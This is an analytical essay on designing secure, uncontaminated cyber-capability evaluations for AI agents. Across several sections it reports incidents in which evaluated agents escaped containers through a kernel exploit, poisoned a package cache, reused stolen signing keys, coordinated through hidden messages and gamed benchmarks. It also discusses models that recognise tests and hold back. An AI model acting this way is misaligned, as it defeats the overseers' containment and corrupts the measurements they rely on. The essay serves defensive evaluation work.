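Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish between inner protections, which depend on the agent's willingness to behave, and outer protections, which are built into the environment. VEX-Bench keeps its labels outside the agent's container and SWE-Test runs its scoring separately, so their claim that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections is too sweeping. Still, containers on one machine usually share the core of its operating system, and a flaw there can let an agent escape. For stronger protection, Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend isolation enforced by hardware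 and separate access rights for the agent and the answers.

They also suggest paying for an attack on the test before using it. Evaluators would give an agent a budget of, say, $10,000 and tell it to cheat. If it fails, and honest agents solve the tasks for less than that, a good score is more likely to reflect skill. A failed attack would be quite reassuring for a task that an agent can solve for $40. If nobody has solved the task, evaluators don't know what an honest solution costs, so they can't compare that cost with the budget. They would also need to repeat the attack with each stronger model.

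### Who keeps the tests

A developer that runs its own tests can keep the targets, prompts and transcripts inside the company, which limits the number of outsiders who could leak them. But the developer also trains the next model, and if the testing and training teams share storage, a transcript can end up in a training set. An agent in training can also find an answer left by an agent under evaluation, much as OpenAI's agents found one another's notes. The developer therefore needs to keep its tests in separate storage that its training teams and agents cannot read. Each run should be able to write to its own log but not open another run's.

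Keeping a test in-house also gives the developer control over a result in which it has a commercial interest. Outsiders have to trust that nobody trained the model on the test or chose the more favorable of two scores.

An outside evaluator can hide the test from the people who train the model, at least until the first run. After that, secrecy depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's servers, every request includes the agent's instructions and the output of its latest commands. By the time the agent succeeds, the developer has received the task, a working attack and usually the flag, even if the evaluator never shared the reference exploit.

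A cloud company may receive the same material. In the VEX-Bench experiments, every request to a model went through Microsoft's Azure service, which received the prompts and the agents' reasoning but not the labels. Evaluators can ask a provider to delete the records and keep them out of training, but they usually can't check that it has. They can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

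Hosting the test environment with another company creates a further risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a customer of Modal, which rents out computing power, had left its sandboxes open to anyone on the internet. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used them as a base for their attack. Modal said its own platform had not been compromised.

Outsiders can instead go to where the records are. Wijk and colleagues did so at OpenAI, and Redwood Research says the company shared unredacted transcripts and allowed them unusually heavy use of its systems for the analysis. This avoids sending sensitive records to another organisation, but the developer still decides what the visitors can see. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

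An evaluator that works for several developers can compare their models on the same secret target. It can also pass the same mistake on to all of them, as happened when Irregular's fictional company turned out to have the same name as a real one.

A government institute can make the same comparisons, and it has no model to sell and no developer as a client. But if it tests each model on the developer's servers, every developer receives a record of the target. If each of five developers' records has an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

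An institute may also need to maintain its own copies of public tests. UK Government BEIS's *CVEBench* is a public fork of CVE-Bench, and the original has since changed. Repairs to the original do not reach a fork unless someone transfers them, so two evaluators can report scores on what appears to be the same benchmark while one of them uses a version that still has an old leak.

The institute could keep its target secret from every developer by running the models on its own machines. The developers would then have to give the institute their model weights, which are among their most valuable secrets, and trust it to protect them.

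## Making targets fresh and retiring them

Even when evaluators hide a target well, each successful run adds to the records they must keep secret. Replacing targets limits the damage from any one leak, but the protection depends on which parts of each replacement are new.

### Clean copies, reskinned copies and new flaws

The easiest way to renew the web shop is to delete it and start a clean copy from the stored image with a new random flag. This removes anything the last agent left on the machine, and the old flag stops working.

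A *reskinned copy* keeps the flaw but changes its surroundings. The shop might become a hotel's booking site, with different web addresses and reservations instead of invoices. A script saved from an earlier run would fail, but an agent that remembers the trick of changing a number in the address would only have to work out where to use it.

To make a target with a *new flaw*, the evaluators restore the missing check and plant a different flaw, such as a password-reset link that works for any account. Remembering how to exploit the old flaw then doesn't help the agent.

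| Route for answers | Clean copy with a new flag | Reskinned copy | New flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory from training | Old flags fail; the method still works | Old flags and scripts fail; the method still works | Closed until the flaw enters training data |
| Web search | Write-ups still work | Write-ups are harder to match to the target | Closed until someone writes about the flaw |
| Version history | Open | Open | Open |
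| Files and graders within reach | Open | Open | Open |
| Notes from other runs | Notes on the old machine disappear; notes on shared services remain | Details in the notes are out of date | Notes about the flaw are useless; notes about the test system still help |
| Theft | Open | Open | Open |

Freshness does nothing about version history, readable files or theft, so it cannot replace isolation.

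A new copy of a target can also be compromised if the image it starts from has been replaced. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI planted their own image in the package service's cache under the name of a trusted image from the CyberGym benchmark. If a target had then started from that cache, it would have run the agents' code and given them control of the machine they were supposed to break into. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. Evaluators can guard against such replacements by storing a hash of the trusted image (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) where agents cannot change it, and checking the image against that hash before each start.

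### How much renaming changes

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of surface changes. Their tool rewrites a Python challenge without changing what the program does, then runs the known solution to confirm that the new version can still be solved. They applied it to 16 challenges from Cybench and InterCode and tested each kind of change with 1,040 attempts across 13 model configurations.

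The models solved 98.0% of the originals and 97.3% of the versions with new names for every variable, function and class. Inserting loops that never run lowered the rate to 88.5%. Adding a mixture of useless loops, conditions, functions and comments lowered it to 64.0%, or 55.7% when the names were also changed.

Renaming made almost no difference, but the reason is unclear. The models may have analyzed the code well enough that the names didn't matter, or they may have reproduced a memorized method. The researchers deliberately chose challenges that leading models could already solve reliably, and a few were so easy that the agent only had to run the supplied program.

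The models mostly had more code to search, so the larger drops are not evidence of memorisation either. Running out of the 200,000-token allowance caused 97.9% of failures, and repeated wrong flags caused only 1.1%. A score on reskinned copies, whether lower or unchanged, therefore does not prove whether the original score was contaminated.

### VAST and its 1,387 instances

VAST, the generator of business web applications that Wan described in November 2026, automates reskinning. It combines a vulnerability with a set of software and a business setting to produce a working application. It can also place the flaw behind a workflow, so the agent has to create a valid record, open a draft and finalise it before the attack can work. A reset command randomises the names and identifiers again.

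Each application has to pass four checks:

1. **Normal use:** an ordinary user can do ordinary things, and no protected data leaks.
2. **Reference exploit:** a working attack succeeds without reading the stored answer.
3. **Negative case:** an attack that skips a required step fails.
4. **Patched version:** switching on the patch stops the reference exploit but leaves normal use intact.

The negative case detects a target whose secret is too easy to obtain. In the web shop, for instance, a visitor who has not logged in should not be able to open any invoice, even with the permission check missing.

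Wan counts the results carefully because cosmetic rewrites can make a benchmark look more varied than it is. VAST has 1,387 instances, but they come from only 81 topics, which draw on 109 vulnerability patterns from public benchmarks and advisories. Wan groups the topics into 72 families. Eleven of these involve leaking a signing key and using it to forge a request, so Wan also gives a total of 62 with those eleven merged into one. An agent that has learned one flaw may pass every cosmetic rewrite of it, so 20 such passes may be little better evidence than one.

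The four checks were insufficient. All 1,597 instances in an earlier version had passed them, but Wan audited 12 of the topics line by line and found that seven lacked the mechanism given in their descriptions. One was meant to involve Kerberos, a login system for company networks, but only looked up a string. Another reported control of the machine without executing any command. Wan withdrew the seven topics and their 210 instances, and kept the other five with narrower descriptions.

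Wan then reran the four checks three times on each of 359 of the remaining instances, and all passed. Wan did not recheck the other 1,028, which are variants of these with different random seeds. The 76 topics outside the detailed audit got less scrutiny. An automated scan confirmed that they contained the expected software and a switch for the patch, but Wan acknowledges that this cannot prove an attacker's input reaches the flaw. The 12 audited topics were added later and made more ambitious claims, so the others may well be more reliable, but I would still want someone to read the code of a sample before relying on the full collection.

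Wan did not measure whether models had memorised any of the tasks, and calls surface randomisation "a mitigation, not proof of contamination resistance". That seems right, especially since the underlying flaws come from public sources.

Changing the workflow can also make a variant much harder. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved seven of nine applications without the added workflow and none of the nine with all of it. In another experiment with three models, spelling out the procedure raised successes from 12 to 76 out of 90. Evaluators who give each model a different variant therefore need to keep the workflow the same. Otherwise, a model may look weaker because its variant was harder.

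### A new test after a perfect score

OpenAI needed new test vulnerabilities when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the agent receives a description of each vulnerability, the patch, and the program before and after the fix, and must then build an exploit. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting tested.

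OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, CVE-2023-6702, even with the patch that came with the task. It then recalled a different vulnerability, CVE-2024-0517, and used that to run its own code, which earns full marks.

In response, OpenAI built an internal set of 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities disclosed from June to August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on this set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

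Astra's fall from 100% to 39.0% may not be due to contamination alone. ExploitBench gives partial credit for intermediate steps, whereas the new set tests whether the agent can run arbitrary code, both in V8 and in official Chrome releases. The new vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, and OpenAI warns that some may not allow arbitrary code execution under the test's conditions, so 100% may be unattainable.

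The old set had become too easy to show how far Astra was ahead of Sol, and this alone would have justified replacing it. Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's 78.5% on the old set and more than three times Sol's on the new one, even using the 11.5% figure.

During the new test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. OpenAI was reporting them to the maintainers when it published the results. Even a test built from known vulnerabilities can therefore produce dangerous new information, which evaluators need to store as carefully as an answer key.

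### Is a flaw fresh once its patch is public?

If a model's training data ends in May, it cannot include reports of a flaw that first became public in July, but the model may still be able to look the flaw up. Once the patch is public, anyone can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong.

Whether access to the patch spoils a test depends on the skill being tested. ExploitBench gives the agent the patch because it tests whether the agent can turn a known vulnerability into an attack. For that purpose, a recent flaw stays fresh until a working exploit is available. If the agent is supposed to find the flaw itself, the patch reveals the answer, so evaluators have to prevent the agent from accessing it from the start.

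The disclosure date can also be misleading, because in open-source software a fix may appear in the public code before anyone announces the vulnerability. Evaluators should date a flaw from its earliest public trace, whether that is the patch or a discussion of the bug.

Sets like OpenAI's also go stale. A later model may train on material from the summer of 2026, including exploits that researchers have published since, so the set may be fresh for only one generation of models. A flaw planted in a private copy has no public patch, so it does not go stale in this way, although it can still leak.

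### Tests on live competitions

New tasks can also come from capture-the-flag contests that are still in progress. CTFusion, which Lee and colleagues built for this, enters several agents through one team account and tracks each agent's solved challenges separately. It forwards the first correct flag for each challenge to the organisers and checks later submissions itself, so one agent's success does not reveal the answer to another and the contest's scoreboard shows only one team.

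The agents succeeded less than half as often on the live contests as on the old benchmark, but GPT-4.1 ranked first, Gemini 2.5 Flash second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet third on both. This suggests that a stale test can sometimes rank models correctly even when it overstates what they can do. The evidence is thin, because the live scores ranged only from 5.1% to 7.1%, and the contests ended before the researchers could repeat the runs enough to calculate reliable margins of error. The researchers also capped each attempt at about $3, so a larger budget might have changed the results.

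Live contests save evaluators the expense of writing tasks. But evaluators can't choose what the tasks test, and they stop being fresh once players start publishing solutions. A bigger drawback for dangerous-capability tests is that contest challenges often run on the organisers' servers. An agent without its usual filters would then have to connect to machines the evaluators don't control, which breaks the rule that everything the agent can reach should belong to the test.

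Rearranging old challenges avoids this problem but does not make them fresh, because a model that has read a solution to one of them can still use it. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) puts 40 existing web challenges into one environment and tests an additional skill by leaving agents to find and prioritise them. The best model captured 11 correct flags.

### How quickly reuse wears out a target

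Suppose each use of a target exposes it with probability q, independently of every other use. The chance of at least one exposure after n uses is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 0.5% and n is 200, the chance is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. These figures are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to q. After 200 uses, the chance is about 18% if q is 0.1% per use and about 98% if q is 2%.

Evaluators can also choose an acceptable risk and calculate how many times to use a target. With q at 0.5%, they could use it 21 times before the chance of exposure passed 10%. Replacing it that often may be practical. Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 hours to set up each CVE-Bench application and write its exploit, or about 14 to 69 minutes per use over 21 uses. Planting flaws automatically can cost far less. CyberForge used about 25 cents of electricity per accepted flaw, although this excludes the human checks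 that a test target would need.

The independence assumption does not match how leaks tend to happen. If 200 runs store their records on one server, a single break-in can expose them all, so the risk depends mainly on the server and much less on the number of runs. Using more targets does not help in that case either, because they all leak together. At OpenAI, responders had to disable 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages, so those runs were not independent.

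The risk per use, q, is also unlikely to stay constant. A failed run may reveal little, but a successful one produces a complete written solution, so q rises as models improve. More capable agents may also be better at finding old records. For these reasons, I would use the formula to compare policies but not to declare a particular target safe.

### When to retire a target

The clearest reason to retire a target is exposure. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, about 18 months after releasing it (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had memorised some of the original fixes. A public write-up of a seeded target, or a transcript stored in the wrong place, is reason enough to retire the target, even without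 proof that models have memorised it.

Secrecy does not prevent saturation. For Astra, OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench because recent models scored too highly for the results to be useful. A wide range of difficulty can delay saturation. Neither Sol nor Astra solved any challenges in the hardest category that Irregular set on real software, so that test still has room to measure stronger models.

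Some targets are defective. When Lee and colleagues prepared the 210 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, they found 26 that lacked necessary files, had setup problems or were in the wrong category. OpenAI retired a biology test partly because of an accidental clue. The model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some versions of Astra from earlier in training worked out that only one protein would bind, because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true".

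Evaluators can sometimes repair a defective test instead of retiring it. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, could not reliably determine whether an agent had found the intended flaw. OpenAI added a second agent to investigate the cause of each crash and reported the problem to the maintainer. Evaluators who repair a grader need to regrade the earlier runs or stop comparing them with the new ones.

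Software also goes out of date. A flaw in a version that nobody runs any more is weak evidence of current danger, and old targets become harder to build as their components disappear. Outdated software around the target is a more urgent problem. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a recently published vulnerability in the Linux kernel of the machine running their containers. They downloaded the public exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine.

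Finally, evaluators may have to withdraw a test because it is dangerous to run. Better isolation can make such a test usable again, though it can't restore the secrecy of answers that have been exposed. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and removed it from its list of available evaluations. By September the company was reporting an ExploitGym score of 42.4% for Astra, so the withdrawal was temporary.

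Replacing a target interrupts comparisons over time. Evaluators can restore these comparisons by running an older model on the new set, as OpenAI did with Sol. They should do this before the older model becomes unavailable. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of a later experiment because it had been deprecated.

### What to destroy and what to keep

Retiring a target takes more than deleting its machine. OpenAI took its compromised package service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials, but agents broke into the service again within days. On 13 July they obtained the key that the service used to sign administrator passes. That key and other leftovers let another model's agents back in on 19 July. Closing individual accounts would not have stopped them, because anyone with the key could create new passes.

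A full teardown therefore has to cover everything that a later agent could reuse:

- **Machines:** delete the target, the agent's own machine and anything else the agent created, then rebuild any shared machine it may have compromised.
- **Credentials:** replace every password, access token and signing key that the agent could have read, even if nothing shows that it did.
- **Caches:** empty package and image caches, and refill them from copies that the agent could not change.
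- **Accounts:** close those made for the test and those the agent opened on outside services, and remove any messages it left, such as the public notes that Mythos 5 wrote for other agents.
- **Domain names:** disconnect them from the target, but keep paying for them while any old copy of the test still uses them.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six running workloads that the agents had created. They also began rebuilding the affected cluster, database and storage.

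Some knowledge can survive in the model itself. OpenAI's research model had trained while agents were using the message board and reaching the internet through the package service. In July, its agents found a new way to leave messages there. Emptying the service could not remove what the model had learned, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives.

Evaluators should copy what an investigation might need before destroying anything. OpenAI preserved files from an outside account its agents had used for storage, and credentials among those files connected its investigation with Hugging Face's. If responders had wiped the account without saving the files, they might have taken longer to make the connection.

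The archive should hold the run transcripts, network logs, the target image or instructions for rebuilding it, the reference exploit, and the grader with its results. It should also record the exact versions and random seeds. For the rechecked VAST instances, Wan recorded the seed, the source code version and a hash of each server file, so that others can later tell which program produced a result. Evaluators should encrypt the archive and store it where neither agents nor training systems can read it, because it contains the answer key.

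## What planted flaws lose in realism

Evaluators can build a fresh target, keep it secret and check it thoroughly, and still learn little about what the agent could do to a real company. People who call a test unrealistic may be referring to any of four kinds of realism, and a seeded target can provide some of these better than others.

| Kind of realism | What a seeded target can supply |
|---|---|
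| The flaw resembles real flaws | Part of it. Evaluators can imitate the form of a real flaw, but they choose its location and must know how to trigger it. |
| The system resembles a working organisation's | Most of it, if they plant the flaw in real software on a large network. Real users and years of clutter are hard to imitate. |
| Defenders respond | All of it, if they add monitoring and someone to act on the alarms. |
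| The agent has an attacker's resources | This depends on how they contain the agent, whether or not they planted anything. |

Only the first row describes a loss caused by planting flaws. *AgentCyberRange* has 110 vulnerabilities, some real and some planted, in 15 real web applications, and eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. Some of these networks contain software that blocks attacks and *honeypots*, decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them. The agents set off honeypots and left warning signs, though they also changed their attacks to get past the defences.

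A test without planted flaws can still lack defenders. Zero Energy, the AISI network with no planted way in, had nobody responding to alarms. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about how the institute builds its ranges, lists poor representation of defensive monitoring as one weakness of capture-the-flag tasks.

### Planted and natural bugs

The best evidence on whether planted flaws resemble real ones comes from tests of conventional bug-finding tools. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers for a total of 733,000 processor-hours on 20 programs with planted bugs. Most of the bugs came from LAVA, a tool that Dolan-Gavitt, who also worked on this study, helped create.

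Three of the programs also contained a total of 50 natural bugs from the public record. The fuzzers found 155 of the 204 bugs planted in those programs and none of the natural ones.

Bundt and colleagues think location may explain much of the difference. LAVA plants bugs in code that ran when the program processed a sample file, so they tend to lie close to the path that ordinary inputs follow. Natural bugs were usually further from it. Many LAVA bugs were also easy to trigger because they check for fixed numbers, which a fuzzer can copy from the program and try one by one.

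Later versions of LAVA made this harder. In one, three values from the file have to satisfy an equation such as

xy − z = C.

If C is 7, the values 3, 4 and 5 trigger the bug, but none of them appears in the program, so a fuzzer can't copy them from there. Planted bugs became harder to find but remained significantly easier to find than natural ones. The researchers recommend against using LAVA-M, the best-known LAVA collection, in future fuzzer evaluations.

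Planted bugs are easier to find than natural ones, probably in part because earlier testers have already removed the easy natural bugs from a mature program, whereas no one has yet tested for the planted ones. This still makes planted bugs less realistic, since an attacker also has to work with the flaws that earlier testing missed.

Collections of natural bugs also have problems. Bundt and colleagues describe Magma, a benchmark of hand-selected known bugs, as high-quality but still fairly small. New tools may also do better on known bugs if they resemble the tools that found them.

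These results apply only partly to AI agents. A fuzzer finds bugs by running a program, while an agent can read a function that no ordinary input file reaches, so a flaw's distance from the usual execution path should matter less to an agent. How the flaw looks in the code should matter more, since LAVA inserts functions with names like "lava_get", which any agent reading the code would notice. CyberForge's edits avoid such obvious names and are fairly close to real patches in shape, but the process still favours flaws that are easy to trigger.

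Planted flaws are therefore probably easier for agents too, though by an unknown amount. DARPA's competition can't answer this, because nobody knows how many natural flaws the systems missed. A better experiment would compare the same agents on planted and natural flaws in the same programs. A mixed collection like *AgentCyberRange* could provide the material.

### FrontierCyber: real systems with nothing planted

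Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes challenges built to test agents on real products without telling them where to look. Each challenge specifies the system, the outcome that counts as success, and the agent's starting access, tools and budget. The agent chooses how to reach that outcome, and a hidden flag or similar marker confirms that it succeeded.

In one challenge, the agent must build a website that runs the agent's code on a machine that opens the page in a browser. In another, the only way into a physical phone is an incoming text message. One model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant.

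Since nobody knows the route in advance, nobody knows how hard a challenge is. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the programming language, the strength of the defences and how closely other researchers have already examined the system. It then sorts the challenges into four bands. These are the success rates that Irregular reports:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
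|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra improved greatly, but the difficulty bands below Elite did not predict the models' results well. Sol did slightly better as the predicted difficulty rose, and Astra solved more of the Hard challenges than the Medium ones. Irregular warns that individual predictions can be wrong and judges a model's capability by the whole collection of challenges. Even so, success in the Hard band is weaker evidence of exceptional skill than you would expect from the name.

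FrontierCyber separated the two models, Astra and Sol, better than some of Irregular's narrower tasks did. On Irregular's short tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, Astra averaged 100% and Sol 85%, so those tasks could not measure any improvement over Astra.

A test on a real product can still use unrealistic settings. Astra found a new vulnerability in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, a barrier that limits what a compromised page can do. Against an ordinary installation, an attacker would have needed a second vulnerability to escape the sandbox. Irregular concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets.

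### Zero Energy: a network with no planted way in

AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The network's corporate, management and research parts each have their own system for controlling Windows accounts and permissions.

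The agent started on a machine with network access but no company account. Its only guidance was an instruction to recover the stored hash of the research administrator's password, a scrambled form of the password that would give it control of the research systems.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

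Zorz reports that the agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on any earlier range. "The Last Ones", a range that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete, in April, had a small and weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts it with the new range, where the models found attack paths that nobody had intentionally placed.

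This is good evidence that a range with a planted route can fail to reveal an important skill, since an agent can follow that route without having to invent its own. But AISI also switched to a harder network and newer models, and a sufficiently difficult planted flaw might have led those models to do the same kind of research.

The test also had gaps that made the attack easier:

- **Defenders:** automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to an intrusion.
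- **Windows protections:** AISI turned off a set of features that includes Credential Guard, which protects stored credentials, because they worked poorly on its virtual machines. This matters because the agents' goal was to obtain a credential.
- **Updates:** the systems had only patches from before September 2026.
- **Setting:** the network was small, with no real users, no old systems left lying around and no cloud service for managing accounts.

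The range's router was misconfigured, which gave the agents a stronger starting position than AISI had intended. An agent could forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach protected internal services directly, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The results therefore show that the models could take over the research systems once they had this access, but not that they could have got past the outward-facing machines.

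If Sol had the same access, the error doesn't undermine the comparison between the models. But it shows that a network without planted flaws can still contain an artificial one. In a seeded range, evaluators can compare the agent's route with the one they intended. Zero Energy had no intended route, so this kind of accident is harder to recognise there.

AISI notes that better software around the model, a larger budget or human help could also have improved the results.

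### The price of leaving the flaw out

The record of a successful run against current software may endanger the software's users until they install a fix. The database vulnerability that Astra found in Irregular's tests was present in several release lines, including the latest. It could let anyone with network access to a vulnerable server run commands there. Irregular is disclosing the vulnerabilities from its tests to the affected parties and withholding the technical details.

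Planting a flaw in real software doesn't remove the risk of producing a zero-day. The agents in *AgentCyberRange* found an unknown vulnerability, not one of the benchmark's own, in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. But a seeded test can succeed without producing a zero-day, unlike a test of discovering new flaws in current software.

Irregular also points out that once a vulnerability is public, finding it again is no longer an uncontaminated test of discovery. It therefore compares models only on the same version of FrontierCyber and at the same time. Evaluators can replace an exposed planted flaw by planting another, but they can't produce natural flaws on demand.

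Failures are harder to interpret as well. Suppose a share s of the challenges is solvable under the test's conditions, and the agent succeeds on a share p of those. Then

observed success rate = s × p.

Astra succeeded on 39% of the Hard challenges. If only half of them were solvable, it succeeded on 78% of the solvable ones. Its zero on Elite challenges could mean that it lacked the skill or that nobody could have solved them. Comparisons between models are less affected, because the share of solvable challenges is the same for both. Astra's success rate on Hard challenges was about 2.3 times Sol's, whatever that share is.

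A reference exploit removes most of this uncertainty from a seeded target. Irregular goes further, arguing that the difficulty of a planted flaw is known by construction. The fuzzing study gives some reason to doubt that claim, because LAVA's creators knew exactly how to trigger each bug, yet it took a large experiment to show how much easier their bugs were than natural ones.

Irregular tries to learn more from failures by placing markers that reveal partial progress. For example, a phone's browser should not be able to discover which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name appears in the reasoning of a model with only browser access, the model has probably found a way past the browser's limits. A marker can reveal partial success but not whether full success was possible.

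Tasks that might be impossible may also lead agents to look outside the test, as in the Hugging Face incident. Evaluators can't remove all such tasks from a test of unknown flaws, so they need especially strong isolation and a way for the agent to give up.

Developers may accept these drawbacks because some of their thresholds concern real systems. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold refers to hardened targets, and success on planted flaws alone can't establish that a model has reached it. Failure on planted flaws can be more informative. If they are generally easier to find, an agent that tries but repeatedly misses simple ones is unlikely to do well against a hardened system.

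### Models that recognise a test

An artificial target may change how hard a model tries and what it is willing to do. The web shop, for instance, might have one manager, no past orders and an account created an hour ago. A model that notices these signs may take risks it would avoid with real people, or hide its ability so that it doesn't look dangerous. It may also infer that there is a flaw to find, since tests usually have solutions.

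The evidence on risk-taking is the most direct. The Anthropic incidents suggest that models may do more harm once they decide their surroundings are fake. AISI describes its own evidence as mixed. It could not be certain when the agents in its July incident understood they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed the scenario was fictional.

Making a target look more real may not solve the problem. In Anthropic's replays, stronger hints that the internet was real affected what Mythos 5 wrote about its situation more than they affected its actions, at least after it had committed to a plan.

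Models can also use knowledge of a test to raise their scores, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp. Recognising only that someone has planted a flaw helps a model less, but it still gives the model a reason to keep looking when a real attacker might reasonably move on.

*AgentCyberRange* gives a rough idea of how much advance information can help. More concrete hints raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 16.1% to 33.0% on web applications and from 31.7% to 46.3% inside company networks. For web applications, the fullest hints gave the vulnerable addresses and the type of flaw at each, so merely knowing that a flaw exists should help much less.

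Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, because an agent that chooses not to solve a task can get the same low score as one that can't. Both Astra models worked for many hours to break into Zero Energy, a simulated network with no real users, so an artificial setting does not always suppress effort. Another model, or the same models on another task, might still hold back.

Evaluators could check whether a bare target makes an agent suspect a test by planting the same flaw in two copies of a web shop, one empty and one with a year of plausible orders and messages. They would compare the success rates and how often the agent's reasoning mentions a test. They would also have to account for the extra material in the fuller shop, which could slow the agent down even if it never suspected a test.

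### The open internet or local copies

The dispute over internet access is about the attacker's resources. A capable human attacker would have open access, and AISI described giving agents the same access as common practice in frontier evaluations. Evaluators can't predict every tool an agent will need, and if an agent fails because it lacks one, they may underestimate a dangerous model.

The case for local copies is that an agent mostly needs software packages, manuals and published attack code, which evaluators can store in advance. The agent's requests then never leave the evaluators' machines. Letting the agent only view and download public pages would be less safe, because a page request can itself carry an attack or stolen data.

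After the incidents in the summer of 2026, AISI and OpenAI both moved towards tighter isolation. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reassessed its test designs. By 1 October it could resume most evaluation activity. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed its testing and began introducing isolated test environments. These decisions show that both organisations considered the old arrangement too risky, but they don't show that a closed test measures the same capability.

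Nothing online describes a freshly planted flaw, so the internet is mainly useful for general tools and reference material. Local copies of these should be enough for most seeded targets. A copy of public vulnerability records and attack code, saved on a known date, could also support a test against a company that has not installed recent updates.

Some attacks need more than stored files. A criminal may deceive an employee, rent a server or buy a stolen password. Evaluators can simulate these steps with volunteers, other AI models and services they run themselves, but the agent may find a simulated employee easier or harder to fool than a real one. The argument for giving the agent outside access is stronger for these attacks, but so is the argument against it, because strangers have not agreed to take part.

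Evaluators could test whether local copies suffice, without running any new risk, by using the records they already have of runs with open access. For each legitimate success, they could list the outside resources the agent used and check whether a stored copy would have worked as well. If nearly all of these resources were packages and public documents, a closed test would lose little. If many successes depended on live services, the evaluators would know which services to copy first.

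## How others can check a result when the target is gone

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model broke into 15 of 20 seeded web shops, but the evaluator has since deleted the shops. An outsider who doubts the result could ask for three things.

| What the outsider wants | What it requires | Effect of secrecy | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same test | The same targets, model and settings | Only the evaluator can do it | Nobody can do it unless the evaluator can rebuild the targets |
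| Reach the same conclusion on new targets | A precise account of the method | Little, if the method is public | None |
| Audit what happened | Transcripts, logs and the grader | Only people with access can do it | None, if the evaluator kept the records |

Rerunning an evaluation is useful for catching mistakes in the set-up, but it can't show that the test was sound. If a flag has leaked, every rerun will reproduce the inflated score. Repeating the evaluation on new targets is a harder test of the conclusion.

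When CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it first reproduced the developer's result on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, to rule out configuration errors. It then compared models on a wider suite that included non-public tests. The developer's figures had put the model level with American models released about two months earlier, but on CAISI's suite it performed like one released about eight months earlier.

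### Keeping the generator and its seed

If a program generates the target shops, the evaluators can delete them and securely store the program, its exact components and the random seed. Running the program again with the same seed should recreate the same shops. Wan recorded seeds for the rechecked part of VAST, but most of its variants were never rechecked.

Rebuilding a target makes a rerun possible, but outsiders still have to trust that the generator plants working flaws and that the evaluators did not try many seeds and keep the batch that suited them. An outside party can prevent this selection by choosing the seed after the evaluators have finalized the generator. A reviewer can also use a new seed to generate a fresh batch of the same kind.

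This works less well when a language model plants the flaws, as in CyberForge, because the model may not make the same edit twice. The evaluators then need to keep a copy of the edits.

### Publishing a hash beforehand

A hash can protect a stored image, and it can also commit evaluators to a set of tasks. The evaluators publish the hash of their tasks before a test and reveal the tasks later. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check whether it matches the published one. This works because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same cryptographic hash.

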